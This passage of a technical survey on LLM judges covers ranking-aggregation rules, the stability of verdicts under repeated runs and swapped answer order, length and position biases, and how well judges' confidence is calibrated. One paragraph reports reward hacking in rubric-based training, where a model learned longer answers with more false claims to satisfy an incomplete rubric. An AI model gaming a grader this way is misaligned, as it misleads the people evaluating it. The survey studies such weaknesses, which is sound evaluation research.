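This is the curve from item response theory with an opponent in place of a criterion's difficulty. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, credit the model to papers by Zermelo in 1929 and by Bradley and Terry in 1952. With $y_{ij}$ equal to 1 if i won a comparison and 0 if j did, and $p_{ij}$ for the probability above, the best strengths maximise

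$$\prod_{(i,j)} p_{ij}^{\,y_{ij}}\,(1-p_{ij})^{1-y_{ij}}$$

At that maximum, each candidate's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair has been compared equally often, the model therefore ranks candidates by total wins, which by Borda's proof is the Borda order. The model is more useful when some pairs haven't been compared, because beating a strong opponent raises a candidate's estimated strength more than beating a weak one.

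An LLM judge can also supply probabilities instead of wins and losses, and using them as $y_{ij}$ preserves some of the margin. But the probabilities may be inconsistent. If a judge gives A a 90% chance of beating B and B a 90% chance of beating C, the model implies 99% for A over C, while the judge may give 55%. Qian, Sun and colleagues point out that the fitted scores are then a compromise between conflicting probabilities, so keeping only the direction of each preference can give a better ranking.

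### One set of results, three orders

Suppose three systems have the following pass rates on five equally important criteria.

| System | Criteria 1–3, each | Criteria 4–5, each | Mean pass rate | Mean rank | RRF, k = 60 | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 64.0% | 1.8 | 0.0809 | 2 |
| B | 78% | 90% | 82.8% | 1.6 | 0.0812 | 1 |
| C | 60% | 85% | 70.0% | 2.6 | 0.0799 | 0 |

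Three criteria rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Kemeny's rule picks A, B, C because it has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the five rankings. It disagrees with each of the last two criteria on two pairs, for a total of four. B, A, C has five disagreements, B, C, A has six, and the other three orders have at least nine. If each criterion's number of disagreements were squared before adding, B, A, C would win with a total of 5, compared with 8 for A, B, C.

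For Bradley–Terry, each criterion counts as one comparison per pair. A beats B by 3 to 2 and C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0. B therefore has seven wins, A six and C two. The fitted model gives A a 42% chance of beating B, even though A won three of their five comparisons, because B's five wins over C raise its estimated strength.

| Rule | Order of all three | Order without C |
|---|---|---|
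| Mean pass rate | B, C, A | B, A |
| Mean rank (Borda) | B, A, C | A, B |
| Reciprocal rank fusion, k = 60 | B, A, C | A, B |
| Bradley–Terry, one comparison per criterion | B, A, C | A, B |
| Copeland | A, B, C | A, B |
| Kemeny | A, B, C | A, B |

The result also depends on a rule's settings. With three candidates and k = 60, reciprocal rank fusion gives the three places 1/61, 1/62 and 1/63 points. These values are almost evenly spaced, so the rule is practically the Borda count. If k is less than 1, first place is worth so much more than the others that A wins. For any rule that gives first place 1 point and last place 0, B wins only if second place earns more than a third of a point. The Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary, objected that changing the points could change the outcome, according to a history published by the Mathematical Association of America.

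### Lost margins

*Rankings Versus Ratings* (2015) sets out three ways to measure the gap between two candidates: the difference in their scores, the difference in their positions, and the sign, which records only who is ahead. Applying these measures to A and B explains most of the disagreement in the table.

| A's lead over B | Criteria 1–3, each | Criteria 4–5, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
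| Score | +2 | −50 | −94 |
| Position | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Sign | +1 | −1 | +1 |

The mean uses the first row, Borda the second, and Copeland and Kemeny the third. When only the sign of each difference counts, A's three 2-point leads outweigh B's two 50-point leads. Cormack and colleagues suspected that their method outperformed majority voting in search because majority voting lets a bare majority of weak preferences overrule much stronger ones.

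The loss is worse when the small leads are noise. If each pass rate comes from 100 prompts and the systems' results are independent, the gap between 80% and 78% has a standard error of 5.8 points. If the rates in the table are the true ones, then on a new set of prompts A would lead B on each of the first three criteria about 60% of the time, and on all three about 22% of the time. A must lead on all three to beat B, so Copeland and Kemeny would usually not put A ahead again. B's lead of 18.8 points in the mean has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so it would almost never disappear. In practice there is less noise, because the same prompts tend to be hard for different systems, but the comparison shows that converting scores to ranks can make an evaluation less stable.

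Ranks can also make the combined result more stable. If the judge's marks on one criterion vary widely between runs, they can shift a mean by any amount, but they can shift a candidate's rank on that criterion only between first and last.

One remedy is to treat leads within the noise as ties. If any lead under 11 points counts as a tie, A and B tie on the first three criteria, B and C tie on the last two, and all five ranking rules give the order B, A, C. But such ties can be inconsistent. With pass rates of 80%, 72% and 64%, the first system ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the first beats the third by 16 points.

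Ranks also can't show whether the best candidate is good enough. If every pass rate in the example were half as high, all the ranking rules would produce the same orders, but B's mean would be 41% instead of 83%. An evaluator who needs to know whether a system is good enough to release has to keep the pass rates, or rank the systems alongside something of known quality.

### Dependence on the other candidates

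Removing C changes Borda's winner from B to A, although nothing about A or B has changed. On the last two criteria, C ranks between B and A, so B's lead over A counts as two places with C included but only one without it. The winner would also change if C stayed but its pass rate on those criteria fell from 85% to 35%. C would then rank last on every criterion, and A would beat B by 13 points to 12.

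The economist Kenneth Arrow gave a similar example in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950). Two voters rank four candidates in the order x, y, z, w, and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. With four points for first place down to one for last, x beats z by 10 to 8. If y is removed, x and z tie, even though all three voters rank y below x.

Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, defends this behaviour, arguing that a third candidate carries information about margins. If it falls between two others, the gap between them is probably larger. For example, when three qualities fall at random between 0 and 1, the gap between two of them is on average 0.5 if the third lies between them and 0.25 if it doesn't. In the worked example, C's position is a correct guide to the margins, since C falls between A and B only on the criteria where they are 50 points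 apart. Maskin proves that if a rule may take into account how many candidates lie between two others, but nothing else about the rest of the field, the Borda count is the only rule that meets a few mild conditions. One of them is that all ballots count equally, which for a checklist means equal weights.

The argument assumes that an observer has no reason beforehand to expect one candidate to differ from another, which is doubtful when a developer chooses which candidates to compare. Suppose someone enters a second version of C that always ranks just below the original. B's lead over A grows from one Borda point to three, and each further copy adds two more, though the copies add no evidence about A or B. A leaderboard with many variants of one model has the same problem.

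Kemeny's rule keeps A first in this example, but removing an option can still reverse its ranking of the others. Suppose three criteria rank the options A > B > C, two rank them B > C > A and two rank them C > A > B. Kemeny's ranking is A > B > C. Without B, the rule ranks C above A, because four of the seven criteria do.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow proved that these problems don't come from a poor choice of rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states the modern version with five conditions. With criteria in place of voters, they are:

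1. Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings, including rankings with ties.
2. Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties. It compares every pair, and if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
3. Weak Pareto: if x is strictly above y on every criterion, x is strictly above y in the result.
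4. Non-dictatorship: there is no single criterion whose strict preferences always appear in the result, whatever the other criteria show.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the result for x and y depends only on how each criterion orders x and y. If two sets of rankings agree about that pair on every criterion, the results must agree about it too.

The theorem is that if there are more than two candidates, and a finite number of criteria, no rule satisfies all five.

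Arrow's proof for two voters, here two criteria, shows how the conditions conflict. Suppose criterion 1 puts x above y, criterion 2 puts y above x, and the rule puts x above y. Then let criterion 1 give the order x, y, z and criterion 2 the order y, z, x. The rule must still put x above y, by independence, and it must put y above z because both criteria do. Since the result is a ranking, the rule must also put x above z, even though criterion 2 puts z above x. By independence, it must do so whenever the criteria disagree in this way about x and z. Repeating the step for the other ordered pairs shows that the result follows criterion 1 in every disagreement, which makes criterion 1 a dictator.

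Staying neutral by calling every disagreement a tie can lead to a contradiction. Suppose criterion 1 ranks three items x, y, z from best to worst, and criterion 2 ranks them z, x, y. Both put x above y, but they disagree about y and z, so y ties with z. It follows that x is above z. But the criteria also disagree about x and z, so those two should tie.

Each rule therefore gives something up. Borda, reciprocal rank fusion, Copeland, Kemeny and Bradley–Terry all give up independence. Deciding each pair by a majority of criteria satisfies independence but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking, as Condorcet showed in 1785. Researchers have measured such cycles in the preferences of individual LLM judges too. A rule that ranks systems on the most important criterion and uses the others only to break ties makes that criterion a dictator. This may be acceptable, since a developer may well want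 accuracy to override style every time.

The formal independence condition compares different rankings of the same candidates, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. It is easy to confuse with a rule's behaviour when a candidate drops out, and Arrow's own example was a candidate who dies after the vote. C's fall from 85% to 35% violates the formal condition, while removing C shows a closely related fault.

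### Does the theorem apply to criteria?

The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that a theorem of this kind doesn't apply to moral criteria, because a criterion, unlike a voter, can rank a given set of options in only one way. If so, the rule doesn't need to handle every possible combination of rankings. The objection has some force for a single evaluation with known results. But a developer normally chooses the rule before seeing the results and reuses it for new systems, so it has to handle many combinations.

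Some combinations of rankings are unlikely, which makes cycles less of a problem. Majorities don't form cycles if all the criteria order the systems in nearly the same way, though the choice of rule then hardly matters. A weaker pattern also prevents cycles. Suppose replies differ only in length, and each criterion has an ideal length and ranks replies lower the further they are from it in either direction. One criterion might favour short replies, another long ones and a third something in between. With an odd number of such criteria and no ties, majority voting always produces a ranking, a result that the economist Duncan Black published in 1948.

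The other option is to use more information than the ranks contain. Arrow's theorem doesn't cover rules that use grades. If the number of graders is odd and at least three, ranking candidates by their median grade satisfies all five conditions, once the conditions are reworded for grades. In the worked example the medians are 80% for A, 78% for B and 60% for C, so A wins whether or not C takes part. But the median, like Copeland and Kemeny, doesn't take into account the size of B's leads. The mean does, and it also compares A and B without reference to C.

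Both depend on a common scale. If graders have very different thresholds for each grade, the grades contain no more information than rankings, and a result closely related to Arrow's applies. The economist Amartya Sen found that knowing the strength of each voter's preferences doesn't help either unless the strengths are comparable between voters. For a checklist, averaging is therefore justified only if someone can say how many points of politeness are worth one point of accuracy, and if the judge's errors don't compress the scores on one criterion much more than those on another. An evaluator who can't establish this may prefer ranks, but then the verdict on two systems can depend on which other systems were ranked.

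## Repeated-run and order-swap tests: how stable a single verdict is

The formulas so far take a judge's errors as given. Researchers can measure part of that error by repeating the same evaluation, or by swapping the order of the two answers, and counting how often the verdict changes. Both tests are easy to run because they don't require knowing the right answer.

### Fifty runs of the same comparison

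Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. The flip rate, the share of verdicts on a pair that differed from the most common one, averaged 13.6%. The median was lower, at 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 pairs. The highest rate was 56%, on a reasoning question. It could exceed 50% because the judge could also declare a tie, which it did in 44% of the runs on that question.

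The flip rate understates how often two runs disagree, because either run can be the one that differs from the majority. The figures for the individual pairs imply that two runs disagree at least 18% of the time. Neither number is an error rate, because the majority verdict can also be wrong. Yagubyan nevertheless counts minority verdicts as incorrect when estimating leaderboard noise.

A majority verdict becomes more reliable as runs are added, but slowly. One run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time, three runs about 90% and 11 runs 95%. The number of runs needed varied widely between pairs. Three were enough to reach 95% for the 14 steadiest pairs, while even 50 were too few for the other 15. On the closest pairs, the 50-run majority is itself uncertain. If a judge prefers one answer in 54% of runs and the other in 46%, a new set of 50 runs will produce the opposite majority about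 a quarter of the time.

Some of the flips aren't random. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so a judge that always prefers the first answer would look as unstable as one that picks at random. At temperature 0, the least random setting, the flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Rewording the prompt while keeping its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

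These numbers probably overstate the instability of a typical evaluation today. The judges are small models from 2024 and 2025, and Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality. The test used only 29 pairs, so each judge's average flip rate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 20%.

### Clear winners with nearly equal scores

Yagubyan also had the judges score every answer separately from 1 to 10, again 50 times. The average scores of the two answers in a pair differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, yet the same judges usually picked a winner when they compared the two directly. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can turn a weak or nonexistent difference into a verdict.

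Some of these small differences are probably real, though. An individual score typically varied by about 0.6 points between runs, so a gap of 0.36 can't be detected by scoring each answer once. It can be detected with fifty scores for each answer, because random variation alone would then leave an average gap of only about 0.1. The scores also averaged 9.3 and 9.4, near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for the better answer to score higher. Yagubyan's significance test found no difference, but it tested whether one model's answers scored higher overall, so gaps in opposite directions cancel.

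Tests on answers of equal quality are better evidence of exaggeration. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that pairwise judges picked a winner between answers that the researchers had matched in quality, while separate scores for such answers were often identical. Distracting features, such as an assertive tone, changed pairwise verdicts more often than they changed the order of the scores. But identical scores are easy to get on a coarse scale, so they don't prove that a judge recognised the answers as equal.

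Scores and pairwise verdicts disagree most when the answers are close in quality. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, collected six answers to each of 650 questions. The answers in the easy version came from six models of very different ability, and those in the hard version all came from one model. Thirteen judges' scores matched their own pairwise verdicts on 46% to 78% of the easy pairs, but on at most 42% of the hard ones.

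### Twenty-one judges

In the largest audit so far, which covers newer and stronger judges, Norman and colleagues ran 21 models from nine providers on three sets of answer pairs. They collected about 541,000 judgments at temperature 0, with most built-in reasoning switched off. The three sets were MT-Bench, which has 2,391 pairs labelled with human preferences; JudgeBench, which has 350 harder pairs in which one answer is objectively correct; and RewardBench, which has 2,981 pairs with one preferred answer each.

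On MT-Bench, raw agreement with the human labels exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge, with an average of 39. The average gap was 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Chance agreement can explain nearly all of the gap on those two sets, but only about 17 points of it on MT-Bench, where the treatment of ties probably explains most of the rest. The judges therefore agree with humans on clear preferences more than the low kappas suggest.

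A judge's result on one benchmark is a poor guide to its result on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, partly because the judges' kappas are much closer together on MT-Bench (0.38 to 0.51) than on JudgeBench (0.27 to 0.88).

For the 17 judges that repeated the evaluation three to five times, single runs matched the majority verdict 97% of the time on MT-Bench and 95% on JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate on MT-Bench was 2.5%, close to the 2.8% that Yagubyan measured at the same temperature. Most single verdicts are therefore repeatable at temperature 0, even from an old and inexpensive judge.

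### Swapping the two answers

Norman and colleagues showed judges every pair of answers in both orders and measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the answer shown first. The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which means that one position won about 69% of Qwen 3 8B's comparisons. The position flip rate averaged 10% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench.

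| Judge | Test-retest reliability | Position bias | Position flip rate, MT-Bench | Position flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |

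(Reliability and bias are for MT-Bench.)

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the most repeatable judges and also the most biased by position.

A judge can be sensitive to answer order even when its overall position bias is low. MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict on 18% of MT-Bench pairs after a swap, but it hardly favoured either position overall because the changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out. Some of the changes were ordinary variation between runs, since its repeated verdicts imply that its verdict would differ between two runs on about 11% of pairs even with the order unchanged. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on JudgeBench, the same calculation gives 2% to 3%. Swapping the answers changed their verdicts no more often than that, so there is no sign that either judge was sensitive to order on these pairs.

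Judges seem to give more stable verdicts when they reason first. On JudgeBench pairs, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports position flip rates of 1.4% to 2.6% for judges that reason before the verdict, compared with 9.7% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning off and 29.3% for Claude's small Haiku model. But two strong judges, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did about as well with little or no reasoning.

Verdicts are still unstable when the two answers are close. Feng and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the steadiest of their 13 judges, gave inconsistent verdicts on 7% of the easy pairs and 25% of the hard ones when the answers were swapped. For GPT-5 Chat, the rates were 14% and 44%. Each judge saw each order once at its default temperature, so these figures also include random variation. Human graders were inconsistent on 15% of the easy pairs and 33% of the hard ones, but a different person judged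 each order, so their figures include disagreement between people.

The usual remedy is to run both orders and declare a tie if the verdicts conflict. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this with five judges. The method raised agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench by 1 to 5 points. On LLMBar, a set in which one answer is always clearly better, it lowered agreement with the correct labels by 2 to 11 points, because a tie is always wrong there. Conflicting verdicts show that the judge is uncertain, but one answer may still be better than the other.

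### Do judges still prefer longer answers?

Early studies found that LLM judges tend to favour longer answers, but Norman and colleagues report that this verbosity bias has almost disappeared. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They contrast this with effects reported in 2023 that accounted for 20% to 40% of the variance, although a correlation and a share of variance are different quantities.

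There are reasons to doubt the result. With 2,391 pairs, random variation would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction, so none of the 21 values is distinguishable from zero. Better answers are also often longer, so even an unbiased judge would normally show some positive correlation. Values this close to zero for every judge are surprising and may reflect a problem with the measure. A correlation across ordinary answers also can't separate a preference for length from a preference for quality. Finally, all the judges used the same prompt.

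A better test is to lengthen an answer without improving it. Soumik had a model expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding new facts, then asked five judges that were also in the larger audit to compare the two versions. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge preferred the longer version minus the share on which it preferred the shorter one.

| Judge | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) | Bias towards the expanded answer (Soumik) |
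|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

The correlations did not reveal Llama's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's strong preferences for padding. The results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are consistent with no preference, since the standard error for 50 pairs can be as large as 0.14. The judges could also recognise useful length. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. Most judges had a stronger bias towards markdown formatting than towards padding, with scores of up to +0.76 when the content was identical.

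The effect also depended on the model in other tests. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, which are trained to score answers, on school maths problems. Four chose the correct solution less often when it was wordy than when it was concise. The fifth chose it more often, 84% of the time when it was wordy and 50% when it was concise. In *AudioJudge* (2025), every judge model preferred the longer of two equally rated spoken answers. This barely affected the overall ranking of the systems, because these pairs made up only about a fifth of the data and the bias didn't favour any particular system.

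Verbosity bias therefore persists, at least in models from 2024 and 2025. A developer can check a particular judge for it with a few dozen padded answers.

### Order effects inside a checklist

Pointwise judging removes the order of the candidates, but the prompt still lists the criteria in some order, and often the possible scores too.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested both kinds of order with six open-weight judges. They first had each judge score a text from 1 to 5 using a list of score descriptions, which they rotated so that every score appeared equally often in each position. A judge that ignored the order would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the score in the last position 31% of the time and the one in the first position 12% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, and GPT-OSS-120B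 had almost no preference.

The bias remained when the scale had only two options. In the worst case, it was equivalent to choosing one position about 59% of the time. But Xu and colleagues took both descriptions from a five-point scale, so a middling text may have fitted neither. The bias could be smaller for a question with a clear yes or no answer, such as whether the kettle reply mentions the free repair.

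The order of the criteria matters too. In one study, judges scored four or six criteria in a single prompt, and a criterion's position in the list had a statistically significant effect on its score in 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion. On a five-point scale, a typical criterion's average score differed by 0.2 to 0.5 points between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions, and the largest difference was 0.8. The prompt told the judges not to explain their scores, and the study didn't include the newest commercial models.

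*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), which included one stronger model, changed the order of eight criteria for assessing business ventures, such as the team and the finances. The scores shifted significantly on all eight for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The better models were less sensitive to order, but scores still shifted significantly on five criteria for GPT-5 and four for GPT-5-mini.

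These shifts can change which answer wins. When Xu and colleagues compared scores from one fixed order of the score descriptions with the average over ten orders, the top-ranked of four answers changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of those changes may be broken ties. A judge that gives whole-number scores at temperature 0 will often rate two answers equally, and averaging over several orders separates them. This would help explain why even GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no position bias, changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts.

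Averaging over ten orders of the score descriptions brought the scores closer to human ratings, but repeating one order ten times achieved only 8% of that gain. For the judges that benefited, three orders achieved about two thirds of the gain from ten. Shuffling the score descriptions between runs is therefore a better use of extra calls than repeating the same prompt. Asking about each criterion in a separate call removes the effect of criterion order, but not the effect of the order of the score descriptions.

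Written criteria can also make a pairwise judge more consistent. Feng and colleagues had judges write criteria once for each question and use them for every pair of answers to it, which reduced inconsistency after swapping the answer order by 16.1%. They suggest that judges otherwise change their standards from pair to pair. The judges still gave one overall verdict per pair, so the result supports using fixed criteria but not necessarily giving a separate verdict on each criterion.

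### Long answers and checklists

A longer answer has more chances to satisfy a checklist. A reply to the kettle customer that includes the shop's entire returns policy would pass the question about the free repair, even if the customer never found the relevant sentence.

Checklist scores rise with length, but that alone isn't evidence of bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a medical answer twice as long as another to the same question scored 0.59 points higher on a rubric and ranked 1.31 places higher in a direct ranking. The analysis controlled for which model wrote the answer, but not for how much useful information it contained.

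*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) tried to separate the effect of an answer's length from that of the criteria it covers. Longer answers to the same question scored higher with all six judges, with median rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. Yet a model whose answers were 2.3 times as long as another's had almost the same average score (0.875 and 0.868). The paper concludes that judges reward the criteria an answer covers and not its length. This is plausible, but the wordier model's answers may have been worse, with their length making up the difference in score.

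*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes criteria that require something to be present from criteria that require something to be absent. Longer answers satisfied more of the "present" criteria but did no better on the "absent" ones. As training on an incomplete rubric progressed, the model's answers grew much longer and contained more false claims. A checklist that lists only things to include does not penalize extra length.

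Training on a checklist doesn't always have this effect. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a model trained on rubric scores for health questions wrote answers averaging 364 tokens, down from 683 before training.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* comes closest to a direct test of whether a checklist reduces verbosity bias. It tested decision models, meant as fast replacements for LLM judges, on pairs where the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. One model's accuracy was 23.3 points lower on such pairs when it compared the answers directly, but only 9.6 points lower when it used a checklist. For another model, simply scoring the answers separately reduced the loss from 26.0 to 12.2 points, so the checklist may explain only part of the first model's improvement. Checking the final answer against a reference removed the loss. There appears to be no published test in which the same LLM judge scores padded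 answers both by checklist and as a whole.

### Some criteria are steadier than others

Verdicts on narrow factual criteria can be almost perfectly repeatable. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 checked 30 answers about software code against 510 criteria five times, and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the criteria. Each criterion was written to cover a single point and make sense on its own. *SWE Atlas* didn't repeat a single overall score for the same answers, so the result doesn't show that splitting the judgment into criteria made it more stable.

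A setting that makes a judge's verdicts more consistent isn't always better. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) had a judge assess 400 code changes five times each with a fixed rubric. The judge's verdicts varied less with no reasoning than with medium reasoning, but the experiment didn't measure which setting was more accurate. The paper also notes that a new rubric for the same task can change the score, and repeated runs with a fixed rubric don't measure that variation.

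Broader criteria are much less stable. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judges the same six yes/no questions about chatbot responses. Some responses answered requests involving violence, crime or other overt harm. Others gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or made automated decisions about people. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between the judges for the English responses.

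| Criterion | Overt harm | Advice and automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Does the response refuse? | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Is it helpful? | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Is it safe? | 0.60 | −0.04 |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Does it consider cultural cues? | 0.03 | 0.19 |

For advice and automated decisions, the judges agreed about safety no better than chance, even though they gave the same label 74% of the time. Much of the disagreement came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. Alpha was low for refusals even though the judges gave the same label 99.8% of the time, because almost none of the responses were refusals and a handful of disagreements was enough to lower it.

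Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested whether each judge agreed with itself, using translations and rewordings instead of identical repeats. When they reworded the advice, alpha was between 0.63 and 0.82 for refusals but only 0.24 to 0.47 for explanations. Not all of the changed verdicts are mistakes, because some rewordings shortened the response or made its conclusion less explicit, which could change whether it gives an explanation.

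Other changes are harder to justify. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled a Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked warnings, but labelled the English original safe even though it lacked them too. The same judge sometimes interpreted "explanation" as the reasoning behind an answer and sometimes as the evidence for it, an ambiguity that a yes/no format doesn't remove.

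## Calibration studies: what a judge's confidence is worth

Repeated runs show which verdicts are stable, but not which are right. Confidence scores are meant to help identify the right ones. If they did, a developer could accept the confident verdicts, send the doubtful ones to a person, and give more weight to the more confident judge when several disagree.

### Calibration and discrimination

A judge's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the judge is right, so that about 80% of the verdicts marked 80% are right. It discriminates if right verdicts tend to get higher numbers than wrong ones. A judge can have either property without the other.

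| | Confidence in the eight right verdicts | Confidence in the two wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80% | 80% |
| Judge B | 99% | 95% |

Judge A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which two verdicts are wrong. Judge B's confidence identifies both mistakes, but 95% is very misleading for verdicts that are always wrong.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. It sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of verdicts in its bin. With bins ten points wide, Judge A's error is 0. Judge B's is 18.2 points, because its average confidence is 98.2% and its accuracy is 80%. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties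 counting as half. Judge A scores 0.5, which is equal to chance, and Judge B scores 1.

A developer who has some verdicts with known answers can correct Judge B's confidence by reading 99% as "right" and 95% as "wrong", if the pattern holds. No conversion can help Judge A, because it gives every verdict the same confidence. Good discrimination is therefore more useful than good calibration to anyone who can get some labels.

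### Overconfidence on hard pairs

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on the 350 pairs of JudgeBench. They measured stated confidence and agreement across ten runs for every model, and they also measured token probability for eight of the models. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points for five of those eight.

| Judge | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Agreement over ten runs | Token probability |
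|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 | 35 | 34 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56% | 33 | 42 | 43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42% | 47 | 54 | 54 |
| Mistral Nemo | 20% | 74 | 69 | 65 |

(Accuracy is for the prompt that asked for stated confidence.)

Stated confidence had the smallest error for six of the eight judges, despite its poor reputation. Agreement across repeated runs did worse because the judges kept repeating their mistakes. GPT-4.1's figures imply that its ten runs agreed about 98% of the time on average, while the majority verdict was right on only 63% of the pairs. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, had the smallest errors of the eight, but this may be partly because a judge that is usually right has less room to be overconfident.

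Six of the 14 judges had accuracy below 50% on a choice between two answers, where guessing would get about half right, and Tian and colleagues don't explain why. The scoring may have counted unreadable or inconsistent verdicts as wrong. If so, the true calibration errors are smaller, at least for the weakest judges.

Some of these badly calibrated judges were still right more often when they were more confident. Tian and colleagues report accuracy above several confidence thresholds, from which the accuracy between thresholds can be calculated. GPT-4.1 was right on 111 of the 133 verdicts with a stated confidence above roughly 90% (about five in six), on 69 of the 127 between 85% and 90% (little better than guessing), and on 41 of the remaining 90 verdicts. Llama 3.3 70B showed a similar pattern with lower accuracy, but Mistral Nemo did not. It put 89% of its verdicts in the top confidence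 band, and only a fifth of those were right.

### Voting with confidence

When several judges disagree, the more confident judges can be given more weight. Tian and colleagues found that weighting votes by stated confidence was no more accurate than a plain majority vote. Both were right on 80.0% of the pairs. A weighting that further penalised uncertain judges reached 81.7%, a gain of six pairs out of 350.

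Their own method gives the judges' verdicts, confidence scores and written explanations to another model, the "fuser", which also sees the two answers and makes the final decision. The best of twelve fusers, Qwen3-235B, was right on 86.3% of the pairs, and its calibration error was 6.4 points, compared with 10.8 for the majority vote. It overruled the majority correctly 34 times and wrongly 12 times, a statistically significant difference.

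However, only four of the twelve fusers beat the majority vote, one tied with it, and seven did worse. GPT-4o overruled the majority correctly 6 times and wrongly 112 times, which brought accuracy down to 49.7%. A developer would need labelled pairs to find out whether their fuser beats the majority vote. The experiment also doesn't show that the explanations caused the gain. The fuser judges the answers itself, so part of the improvement may come from adding one more verdict by a strong model.

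### Which verdicts would humans share?

JudgeBench has correct answers, but most chatbot evaluations have only human preferences. In those evaluations, a judge's confidence is useful if it is higher when humans agree with the verdict than when they disagree. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of confidence on four sets of human preferences, covering chat, instruction following, helpfulness and harmlessness, and summaries. The table gives the average AUROC over the four sets.

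| Source of confidence | Mistral-7B | Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.58 | not tested | not tested |
| Output probability | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Trained estimator, ordinary ranking loss | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Trained estimator, adaptive margin | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Stated confidence and output probability were only slightly better than chance. On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, output probability scored 0.53 to 0.55 for all three judges.

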